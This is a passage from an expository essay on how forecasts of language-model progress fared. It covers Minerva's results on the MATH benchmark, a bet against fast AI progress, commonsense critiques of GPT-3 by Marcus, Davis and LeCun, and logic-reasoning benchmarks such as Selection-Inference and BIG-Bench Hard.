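How much of the improvement one credits to size depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose we start with the smallest PaLM, at 1.5%, and enlarge it first. Size then adds 7 points, technical training another 25 and voting 17. If we train the small model on technical text first and then let it vote, those steps add 13 and 11 points, and enlarging it at the end adds 25. Both routes end at 50.3%. A larger model got more out of the technical text and more out of voting, so the three contributions can't be cleanly separated.

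Data made the most visible difference. The smallest Minerva, with one solution per problem, scored higher than a PaLM more than 60 times its size. But even with voting it reached only 25.4%, so data and voting would not have reached the 40% target without a larger model.

The table may understate how much size helps for the largest model. The 540-billion-parameter model received only 26 billion tokens of technical training, less than a quarter as many as the 62-billion-parameter model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues described it as highly undertrained by comparison.

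The table also doesn't show how much the written steps contributed, because all the models were prompted to write them. PaLM's 8.8% suggests that steps did little for a very large model trained on too little mathematics. On GSM8K, steps alone had tripled the same model's score. Technical training added little there, raising the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, presumably because PaLM's original training had already covered the mathematics in school word problems.

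A general model's score also weakens the case for specialised training. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI was already offering to the public, and it solved 19.1% of the MATH problems without voting or Google's technical text. The forecasters had predicted 12.7%. OpenAI published too little about the model's training to show how much mathematics it included.

### Mistakes and lucky answers

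Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter versions of Minerva on 216 problems where both had a fairly clear favourite answer and only one model was right. The larger model was right on 201 of them. On those 201, the smaller model reasoned incorrectly in 82, miscalculated in 70, misunderstood the question in 22 and used a false fact in 16. Most of the rest were answers with no working or appeals to mathematical facts that don't exist.

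Calculation had become a smaller obstacle than the early work on addition suggested. Without a calculator, the largest Minerva model got over 80% of 10-digit sums and over 20% of 18-digit sums right.

A model scored only on its final answer can be right by luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. The rate was under 5% on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest, though the latter figure is uncertain because the sample had only 20 problems at each level. Removing 8% of the correct answers would lower the model's single-solution score from 27.6% to about 25%, still far above any score from 2021.

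They also checked whether Minerva had memorised the test, since some MATH problems are available online. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved with the largest majorities, searched the mathematical web pages for similar passages, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained the problems. They reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Finally, they compared the model's solutions with the official ones. The model closely copied the official solution, usually a short one, on only 160 of the 5,000 test problems. Accuracy held up when they discarded the solutions that most resembled the official ones.

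The search covered the new web pages but not all of PaLM's original training data. If PaLM had memorised many of the answers during that training, however, it would probably have scored better than 8.8%. Together, the checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, though 20 altered problems is a small sample.

### Why the forecasts missed

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The average participant stood to win only about $80 per benchmark over four years, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without those limits. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

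Other skilled forecasters made the same mistake. In a 2022 tournament, generalists with strong records first gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be at most 55%. According to Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, they had failed to predict Minerva, which came out at about the time they submitted these forecasts. AI specialists gave higher forecasts, possibly because they had already heard about Minerva.

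The forecasters had little evidence. The best existing score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a model released in 2019, and few people had tried anything else. A low score after so few attempts is weak evidence of how hard a test is. The history of other tests would have justified a wider range. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

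In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) listed the improvements that researchers could still make. He noted that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced a correct, properly reasoned solution among its 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems, while voting found the right answer for only 43%. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore add up to 25 points without changing the model. He expected smaller gains from more technical training, better prompts and a better-trained version of PaLM, and gave a median forecast of 73% for June 2023.

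The actual result was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics. Steinhardt credited the largest part of the gain, about 8 points, to training the model on its own successful step-by-step solutions, and about 5 points to its larger size. He had named most of the sources of the gain but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text.

His method worked better than extending the 2021 trend because it started from things that researchers knew how to do but hadn't yet combined. His forecast was also easier to make, because by July 2022 the best score was in the middle of the scale and Google had described in a detailed paper how it reached that score.

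### A bet against fast progress

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* responded to a post claiming that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026, or by 2030 at odds of three to one in their favour. The events included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and a training run costing $1 billion. Two people took the bet.

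The ban on calculators also covered programs that the model writes and runs. Some competitions accept only whole numbers below 1,000 as answers, so a short program can sometimes solve a problem by trying every possibility, without using the idea the problem is meant to test.

After Minerva, Matthew Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He also read the MATH problems for the first time, having previously relied on descriptions of them as competition-level. Many were routine exercises, and he later estimated that about 80% required no sophisticated mathematical intuition. He took Minerva's results mainly as evidence that the test was easier than he had believed, and less as evidence that language models were better at mathematics.

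Barnett had a point about the test, but the models of 2021 did badly even on routine problems. The best GPT-2 model solved only about 15% of the problems at the easiest level. If so much of MATH was routine, the low scores reflected a lack of basic mathematical skill that further training could supply, and a forecaster who had read the problems might have expected rapid progress.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, years before the deadline. Barnett (2021) had also asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, what the record would be at the start of 2025. The record was 94.8%, above the score of the Olympiad medallist in the original human test. In 2021, the professional forecasters had expected 52% by mid-2025.

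The bet was a poor test of the larger disagreement about when AI would change the world. Several readers objected that someone could consider dangerous AI quite possible without expecting two of these events by 2026. Barnett himself saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. His loss mainly showed that he had underestimated progress on particular tests.

### From MATH to the Riemann hypothesis

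The Olympiad gold medal came in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Results in research mathematics followed within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib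 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had published in October took a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

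### Refutation or the advance the paper called for

Minerva didn't test the conditional claim in the MATH paper, because it changed the training text and the way the model answered as well as the size. PaLM comes closer. Extrapolating the line through the GPT-2 scores to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% even with written steps. PaLM hadn't been fine-tuned on MATH, and fine-tuning would have raised its score, so the match is partly luck. Still, PaLM was 360 times larger than the best GPT-2 and, with no special mathematical training, scored only 2 points higher. The davinci-002 score fits the line less well. If that model had 175 billion parameters, like the original GPT-3, the line gives 9.5%, half its actual score.

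Whether Minerva was the new algorithm that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for depends partly on what counts as one. Minerva kept PaLM's network and training task, and Lewkowycz and colleagues named the dataset as their main novelty. Majority voting and chain-of-thought prompting, both only months old, count as new methods, but they are simple. The MATH paper's conclusion referred to "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", which suggests something harder to find than cleaner web data and majority voting.

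The paper was therefore right that enlarging the models of 2021 was a bad way to solve MATH, and right to look for alternatives. It had already begun to develop one, better mathematical training data. But it mistakenly made the alternatives sound distant. Readers who took 10³⁵ as a measure of how hard the problems were for language models in general expected a long wait, but Minerva arrived less than 16 months after the paper.

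## Commonsense: hand-written tests and benchmark estimates

Responses to everyday situations are harder to mark than Minerva's answers to competition problems, which have one right answer each. There are several sensible things to do about stained trousers, for example, and many more that are not quite sensible. Critics who doubted that language models would acquire common sense relied on two kinds of evidence. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote short stories for GPT-3 to continue and graded its continuations themselves. Researchers at DeepMind used multiple-choice benchmarks and extrapolated the scores to larger models, much as the MATH and GSM8K papers had done.

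### Grape juice and a table saw

Marcus and Davis described some of GPT-3's stranger continuations in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020). In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

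In another test, a dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half. A table saw is built into a bench, so it can't cut a standing door, and removing the top half wouldn't widen the doorway. In a third test, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but he owns a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court and a bailiff shows him in.

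Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned how words go together but nothing about the world. They wrote that more data gives "a better, more fluent approximation to language" but not trustworthy intelligence. They presented GPT-3's failures as the same ones Marcus had found in the much smaller GPT-2, so their argument amounts to a claim that scale alone is not enough.

The article drew on a longer list of tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They graded 157 tests and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. He ran most of them twice, once with the model always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. The choice of setting could change the grade: when a prompt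 said that your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo when you were born, GPT-3 gave your birthplace as Barcelona under the first setting and Tokyo under the second.

Marcus and Davis's totals don't measure how often GPT-3 shows common sense. They wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on the game AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those that got reasonable answers, without recording how many. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the tests to measure progress, though two years later they and one of their critics did so.

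### What a failed prompt can show

Gwern Branwen, who documented the early discovery of step-by-step prompting, objected to this way of testing. He argued that a good answer shows that a model has some ability, unless it was lucky or had memorised the answer, but a bad answer may only show that the prompt was bad. GPT-3 continues text, and a sensible answer may not be the natural continuation. For example, a story that dwells on a drink you can't smell reads like the start of a poisoning, and a writer might well end it with a death.

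A 2020 exchange in AI Dungeon is an example of GPT-3 giving a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. A player asked a character how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, and GPT-3 had the character answer eight. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

Marcus and Davis had expected this defence. They showed that GPT-3 could answer the grape juice question correctly if a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, then offered "dangerous" and "safe" as options. But they argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. One right answer to a two-option question is also weak evidence, because a guess would be right half the time.

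The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Branwen's point matters for forecasting, because an ability that appears under some prompts can become dependable with better prompts or training, as happened with school word problems. Marcus and Davis cared about whether people could trust the system in 2020, and for that its average behaviour matters more than its best. They were wrong to treat unreliability as proof that GPT-3 had inferred nothing about the world, because a model with patchy knowledge would fail in much the same way.

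### Six prompts and then eighty

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that current AI technology was on a clear path to human-level AI. He gave the latest version of GPT-3 six prompts that an earlier version had failed in the 2020 article. It got four right and one wrong, and its answer to the sixth was questionable.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by rerunning almost the whole set. They ran each of 80 prompts once on text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that did well on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting.

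| Grade | 2020 (157 tests) | 2022 (80 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

They objected that Alexander had retested only earlier failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They had found some decline. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

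A model that answers erratically might get each of these prompts right half the time. If someone retries six prompts it failed, it will get about three right without having improved, so four out of six is weak evidence of improvement.

The larger rerun doesn't show that GPT-3 had stopped improving, either. With so few tests, the true change in the success rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18. The grading also varied. In 2020 Marcus and Davis passed a continuation in which a napkin used to stir lemonade disintegrated and the narrator's hands got sugary. In 2022 they failed one in which the napkin fell apart and got all over the narrator's shirt. They also failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon, though they called it fine except for its suggestion to ask for a fork.

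A count of failures also doesn't show how bad each one is. In 2020 GPT-3 continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the 2022 version was much less likely to produce something so bizarre, mostly stayed on the subject, and made subtler errors. One of these errors concerned a photograph said to show both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928, when it should have concluded that it was a fake.

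The improvement was real but hard to quantify, and it was small by the strict standard Davis and Marcus chose. The same version of GPT-3 made a much larger gain on GSM8K, where changing the prompt raised its score by more than 30 points, but Davis and Marcus did not try different prompts in their rerun.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more theoretical reason to doubt that text could teach common sense. He explained it in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *Yann LeCun*. Babies can hardly act on the world in their first months, he said, but they learn an enormous amount about how it works by watching it, and this may be the basis of common sense. A learner driver who has never gone over a cliff knows what will happen if the car turns towards one. LeCun thought that people greatly overestimate the importance of language to intelligence,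 and that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

LeCun's best-known example from the interview is an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

Like Bender and Koller's, this claim is about what text can teach in principle. LeCun still supported training by prediction, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that having machines fill in missing information was "our best shot at the moment". He wanted them to do it with video, which is harder. A model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary when one is missing, but nobody knew how to do the same for every way a video might continue.

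The premise about text has some support, because people do leave out what everyone knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. But a model could pick up a rule that no sentence states by learning to predict what comes next in many stories where, for example, waiters carry glasses on trays or books fall when somebody knocks over a desk. A model could learn addition from examples of sums for the same reason.

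GPT-4, released in 2023, answered the table question easily, so LeCun's example soon failed as a forecast of what GPT models could answer. It is less useful as a test of his theory, because transcripts and discussions of the interview put the missing explanation into text that later models could be trained on. GPT-4 also accepted images, so it may not have learned from text alone. New questions about physical situations are a better test, and DeepMind had been using several thousand of them on models trained only on text.

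### Hiding the question

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and four possible endings. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.
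- PIQA gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it. To make Halloween lanterns, you can draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each.
- WinoGrande leaves a gap in a sentence and offers two people or things to fill it. Adam loved dogs but Jason was afraid of them, so only one of them petted the poodle.
- Social IQa asks about people's feelings, motives and likely actions, with three options. Jordan was in charge of the food for a camping trip and left it all at home, so he felt horrible about letting his friends down.

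As in the Gopher study, the option that a model found most probable counted as its choice.

The researchers then had the model choose among the options without seeing the question. This answer-only baseline should score close to chance if the wrong options are as plausible in themselves as the right one. An expanded version of the study, *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022), used the Gopher models. The table gives the largest model's scores, in percent, without solved examples.

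| Benchmark | Guessing | Question hidden | Question shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |

Gopher scored 80.5% on PIQA and only 7 points lower without the question, which states what the instructions are for. Comparing 80.5% with the 50% expected from guessing would therefore greatly overestimate how much its score depended on the question.

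Larger models also got better at choosing the right answer without seeing the question. The answer-only score on HellaSwag rose from 25.8% for the smallest Gopher model to 57.0% for the largest. Li and colleagues therefore argued that a fair measure of common sense is the gap between the scores with and without the question. On PIQA this gap was 7.4 points at 7.1 billion parameters and 7.3 at 280 billion, so by this measure the last 39-fold increase in size brought no improvement.

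But subtracting the baseline may also remove some real common sense. If one option is to dry a shirt in a bucket of water, a person can reject it without knowing the question. A model that does the same may be relying on a quirk in how people wrote the wrong options or on facts about water, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

WinoGrande and Social IQa avoid the problem, since their answer-only scores are close to chance. Size helped a good deal on WinoGrande, where the gap grew from 12 points at 7.1 billion parameters to 20 at 280 billion. In the 2021 version of the study, Li and colleagues said they expected their findings to hold for models larger than 7 billion parameters, but the 280-billion-parameter model did noticeably better on WinoGrande than that suggested.

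### How to score an answer

Li and colleagues also found that the way of comparing the options made a big difference. The simplest method is to take the probability of each whole option, but this favours short ones. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. The short option has a probability of 0.01 and the long one 0.0016, so the short one wins, even though the model found every word of the long one more likely. Averaging the log probability over the tokens reverses the result. A third method subtracts how likely the option would be without the question:

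score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

This rewards options that the question makes more likely, and removes the advantage of options that are common phrases.

In the 2021 study, the 7-billion-parameter model scored from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, depending on the scoring method and prompt layout. That 16-point difference is larger than the 14 points gained by making the model about 160 times larger, from 44 million parameters to 7 billion. The same choices changed the score by nearly 20 points on HellaSwag but only about 2 on WinoGrande. These choices have nothing to do with common sense, so a forecast that extrapolates such scores depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

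### Sizes for human-level scores

Gopher was the largest model available to Li and colleagues, so they fitted a log-linear trend to the six Gopher models and extended it to human scores. The table gives their estimates alongside the scores of UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on six commonsense datasets, including these four.

| Benchmark | Gopher | UNICORN | People | Parameters needed |
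|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 93.9 | 95 | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 80.5 | 90.1 | 95 | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 71.1 | 91.3 | 94 | Over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 50.2 | 83.2 | 84 | Over 10¹⁸ |

Li and colleagues called the three larger sizes infeasible at present and concluded that making models larger would probably not bring human-level scores in the near future. They suggested training directly on commonsense questions, learning from images as well as text, or giving models a body.

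The estimates are as fragile as those for mathematics. For HellaSwag, the line through all six models rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters and predicts a score of about 85% for Gopher. Gopher scored 79.1%, so progress was already slowing. A line through only the two largest models rises by about 6 points per tenfold increase and reaches 95% at about 120 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times the published estimate.

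For Social IQa, a line through the published scores without solved examples in the prompt reaches 84% only at about 10²⁷ parameters. By that estimate, "over 10¹⁸" was if anything too low. But with 64 examples in the prompt, Gopher's score rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, while the smallest model's fell slightly. The line through these scores is more than twice as steep and reaches 84% at about 10¹⁷ parameters, about ten billion times fewer than the first estimate.

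UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on benchmark questions, had already come within a point of the human score on Social IQa. Li and colleagues excluded such training from their estimates because they wanted to know what a model learns from ordinary text, and training on a benchmark's own questions may also teach a model that benchmark's quirks. UNICORN's result is therefore consistent with the estimates, but it shows that a model of modest size could learn whatever the tests require.

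Later models can be used to check the trends. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Gopher. Meta tested it on these four benchmarks without giving it solved examples. The last column gives the model size at which a line through the Gopher scores would reach Llama 2's score.

| Benchmark | Gopher, 280 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Size on the Gopher trend |
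|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 85.3 | 310 billion |
| PIQA | 80.5 | 82.8 | 270 billion |
| WinoGrande | 71.1 | 80.2 | 9 trillion |
| Social IQa | 50.2 | 50.7 | 220 billion |

On WinoGrande, Llama 2 did as well as the trend predicted for a model 130 times its size. On the other three benchmarks, it matched the prediction for a model only three to four times its size, a much smaller error than in the forecasts for mathematics. On Social IQa it did hardly better than Gopher. As long as researchers asked the questions in the same way, better training raised scores slowly, about as Li and colleagues had expected.

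Social IQa itself may be partly to blame. One question describes a person who takes another teacher's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and asks what she is like. The options include "giving" and "very generous", but only the second counts as right. Another asks what a person needed to do before staying out for the evening and resisting somebody's attacks. The correct answer is listed as finding somewhere to go, but making a new plan is also an option. Knowing more about people helps little with such questions compared with knowing how the answer writers think, which a model can learn from examples.

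GPT-4 reached the human level on HellaSwag in March 2023, when OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% with ten solved examples in the prompt. On WinoGrande, with five examples, it scored 87.5%, a level that would take about 170 trillion parameters according to the Gopher trend. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, but the estimate of 1.4 trillion parameters for HellaSwag may have been about right. It was the only one of the four estimated sizes that a company could have tried to build at the time.

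### When writing out the steps helps

All of these scores were obtained without letting the model write out its reasoning. Jason Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, also tried it on commonsense questions and found that the benefit depended on the kind of question. The table gives the scores of the largest PaLM model.

| Test | Standard prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
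| StrategyQA | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| Sports understanding | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.1 | 79.9 |

StrategyQA questions need facts that the question doesn't mention. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, a model has to recall that a pear is less dense than water and infer that it would float. The sports test asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. A sentence in which a soccer player catches a pass in an American football final is implausible. Writing down the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to makes the mismatch easy to see. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored higher on this test than a sports enthusiast, who got 84% without looking anything up.

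CommonsenseQA questions mostly ask for a single association, such as where somebody would go to be among people. There is little to break into steps, and the gain from prompting was less than 2 points. The gain had also been small on one-step arithmetic problems. Prompting did less to overturn the forecasts about common sense than those about mathematics, because much of common sense is knowledge that a model either has or lacks.

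Written steps can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 answered that the cow must first be buried and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive in nine months. In another version, it answered that a vet could revive the cow with a defibrillator, but that the cow would more likely stay dead. When Davis asked how much milk a dead cow would give in the next week, GPT-3 gave two solutions, a logical one that came to none and a mathematical one that came to 49 gallons.

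Davis said he had chosen these examples to some extent because GPT-3 failed on them, though they were representative of most of his experiments. They don't show that GPT-3 lacked the concept of death. When he asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, rather than when, GPT-3 answered no. Asking "when" assumes that the cow will come back to life, and GPT-3's answer was an attempt at a sensible chain of steps based on that assumption.

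Another of his questions was harder to answer from familiar phrases: what would an astronaut in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility see if she looked towards the Earth during a solar eclipse on Earth? In GPT-3's answer, she saw the Earth as a black disk in front of the Sun, which is the view during a lunar eclipse. In a solar eclipse the Moon is between the Sun and the Earth, so she would see a sunlit Earth with the Moon's small shadow on it. Picturing where the three bodies are helps in answering correctly, and LeCun thought text could not supply that kind of knowledge.

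### Trick questions and the long tail

As models reached human-level scores on the older benchmarks, test writers turned to questions that lead a careless reader towards the wrong method, as the dead cow question did. One question in SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test released in 2024, gives the number of ice cubes somebody adds to a frying pan each minute while frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, but the question looks like a problem about averages. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. The best model at the test's release, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%.

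These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but misleading questions still caught them out in 2024, when they scored 42 points below people. The gap shrank to about 7 points in little more than a year. As with MATH, it would have been a mistake to treat the early scores as a lasting limit.

LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. He attributes their odd mistakes to how companies train them. Developers train the model on experts' answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite. When asked a version of a question that the training didn't cover, "the system that appeared amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid".

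This is a weaker claim than the one about the table. In 2022 LeCun named a fact that he said a text-trained model would never learn. In 2026 he predicts that there will always be some question that a model gets wrong, without saying which. That prediction is nearly certain to come true, and it is also true of people. His more substantive remaining claim is about planning. He wants a system to have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action, so that the system can compare plans before acting. He says that a "pure" language model doesn't do this, and that models which generate many lines of reasoning and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure.

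By this definition, success with such a model would not count against his position. The verifier that OpenAI used on GSM8K in 2021 already fits the description, and later systems that learned from ratings of their own answers partly fit it. His position is therefore compatible with almost any score a commercial model gets on a commonsense test. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field, and expects them to do so by making predictions in a more abstract form than words or pixels.

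Davis and Marcus have kept to the standard of reliability they set in 2020. Davis concluded in 2024 that no system could reliably combine elementary mathematics with common sense, and Marcus has continued to criticize language models as unreliable. Benchmarks that report a single average score don't test reliability well. A model that scores 95% on HellaSwag still picks the wrong ending for one everyday scene in twenty, and its users can't tell from the score which scenes those will be.

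## Logic puzzles and planning

In 2021, two groups made almost opposite forecasts about logic. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose MATH paper gave the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters, expected larger models to solve LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, soon if trends continued. Rae and colleagues had seen little benefit from size on some of the logic tasks they tested Gopher on, and doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on them.

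In one LogiQA question, David knows Mr. Zhang's friend Jack, and Jack knows David's friend Ms. Lin. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai. The solver must name the person who fits both descriptions. The answer is David, because he knows both Jack and Ms. Lin.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their forecast on several sizes of UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions. Gopher had no such training, so each forecast could have been right about the models it was based on. In 2023 Hanmeng Liu and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* that GPT-4 scored about 72% on a revised version of LogiQA, compared with 86% for people. Hendrycks and colleagues were right to expect large gains, though two years had not been enough to reach the human level.

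### Good steps and bad chains

In May 2022, DeepMind's *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins) tested the Gopher models on 50 logic tasks to see where they went wrong. The models were fairly good at drawing a single conclusion from one or two statements, but did worse when a problem included irrelevant facts or required several conclusions in a row. On the 38 multiple-choice tasks, even the 280-billion-parameter model averaged only 13.6% above chance.

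A short problem from the paper has three rules and one fact:

- Red people are nice.
- People who are both kind and red are white.
- Nice people are kind.
- Fiona is red.

The question is whether it follows that Fiona is not white. Fiona is red, so she is nice, and therefore kind. Because she is kind and red, she is white, so the answer is no. Each step is trivial, but the solver has to use the third rule before the second and remember at the last step that Fiona is red.

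Creswell and colleagues had the model solve such problems in a loop:

1. **Selection.** The model sees the rules, the facts and the question. A program checks how probable the model finds each statement as the next one to use, and takes the most probable. It repeats this until it has enough statements for one step.
2. **Inference.** The model sees only the selected statements, without the question, and writes what follows from them.
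3. **Update.** The program adds the new conclusion to the list of facts and returns to the first step.

The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the last conclusion is the answer. In Fiona's case, the model would pick the first rule and the fact that she is red in the first round, then add "Fiona is nice" to the list. When the model could write its selection freely, it often made up facts. Making it choose from a list prevents this, and a follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), kept the restriction.

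The table gives average accuracy in percent on ten of the tasks, with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.9 | 31.2 |
| Chain of thought | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.8 | not reported |

The smaller model, run in the loop, beat a model 40 times its size. The 2.9% score exaggerates how much the loop helped, because answers had to match the expected words exactly. When the same small model only had to choose among listed answers, it scored 57.3%, though guessing correctly is also much easier in that format. The large model scored 51.5%, and Creswell and colleagues suggested that it might rely on what it had learned from ordinary text, such as that sheep fear wolves, even when the puzzle's facts were different.

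Creswell and colleagues then fine-tuned separate 7-billion-parameter models for selection and inference. The inference model was right more than 99% of the time after only 300 training steps. The selection model took far longer to train and did worse on problems with long proofs. Choosing the first statement of a five-step proof requires some idea of the other four, which they described as a need for planning.

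These results support the view that logic needed something besides size, since a better procedure helped more than a 40-fold increase in parameters. But the researchers also made the problems easier by supplying all the necessary facts, setting the number of rounds and carrying each conclusion forward. The models could already perform single steps but lacked a reliable way of selecting the next one.

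### Twenty-three tasks below the human average

By 2022 the best language models had beaten the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in BIG-bench, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). In October 2022, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues collected difficult tasks from the rest in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks that had too few examples, no human scores or answers that were hard to mark, and then every task on which a model had already beaten the average rater. This left 23 tasks, which they called BIG-Bench Hard.

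In one puzzle, seven people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs several times, and the model has to say which ball a particular person ends up with. The puzzle requires no special knowledge, but a solver who loses track of one swap will probably get the answer wrong.

The earlier BIG-bench results came from models that answered directly. Suzgun and colleagues instead gave the models three examples with written steps for each task. PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex (the GPT-3 version also known as code-davinci-002) did so on 17. Codex's average score rose from 56.6% to 73.9%. The models had not changed, so Codex needed only a different prompt for most of the tasks that had seemed too hard for it. The average rater is not a very high standard, though, and the best raters scored about 94%.

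*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025. It also identified weaknesses in that benchmark. Eight of the tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those questions right. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle, and a model could learn that without working out the shape.

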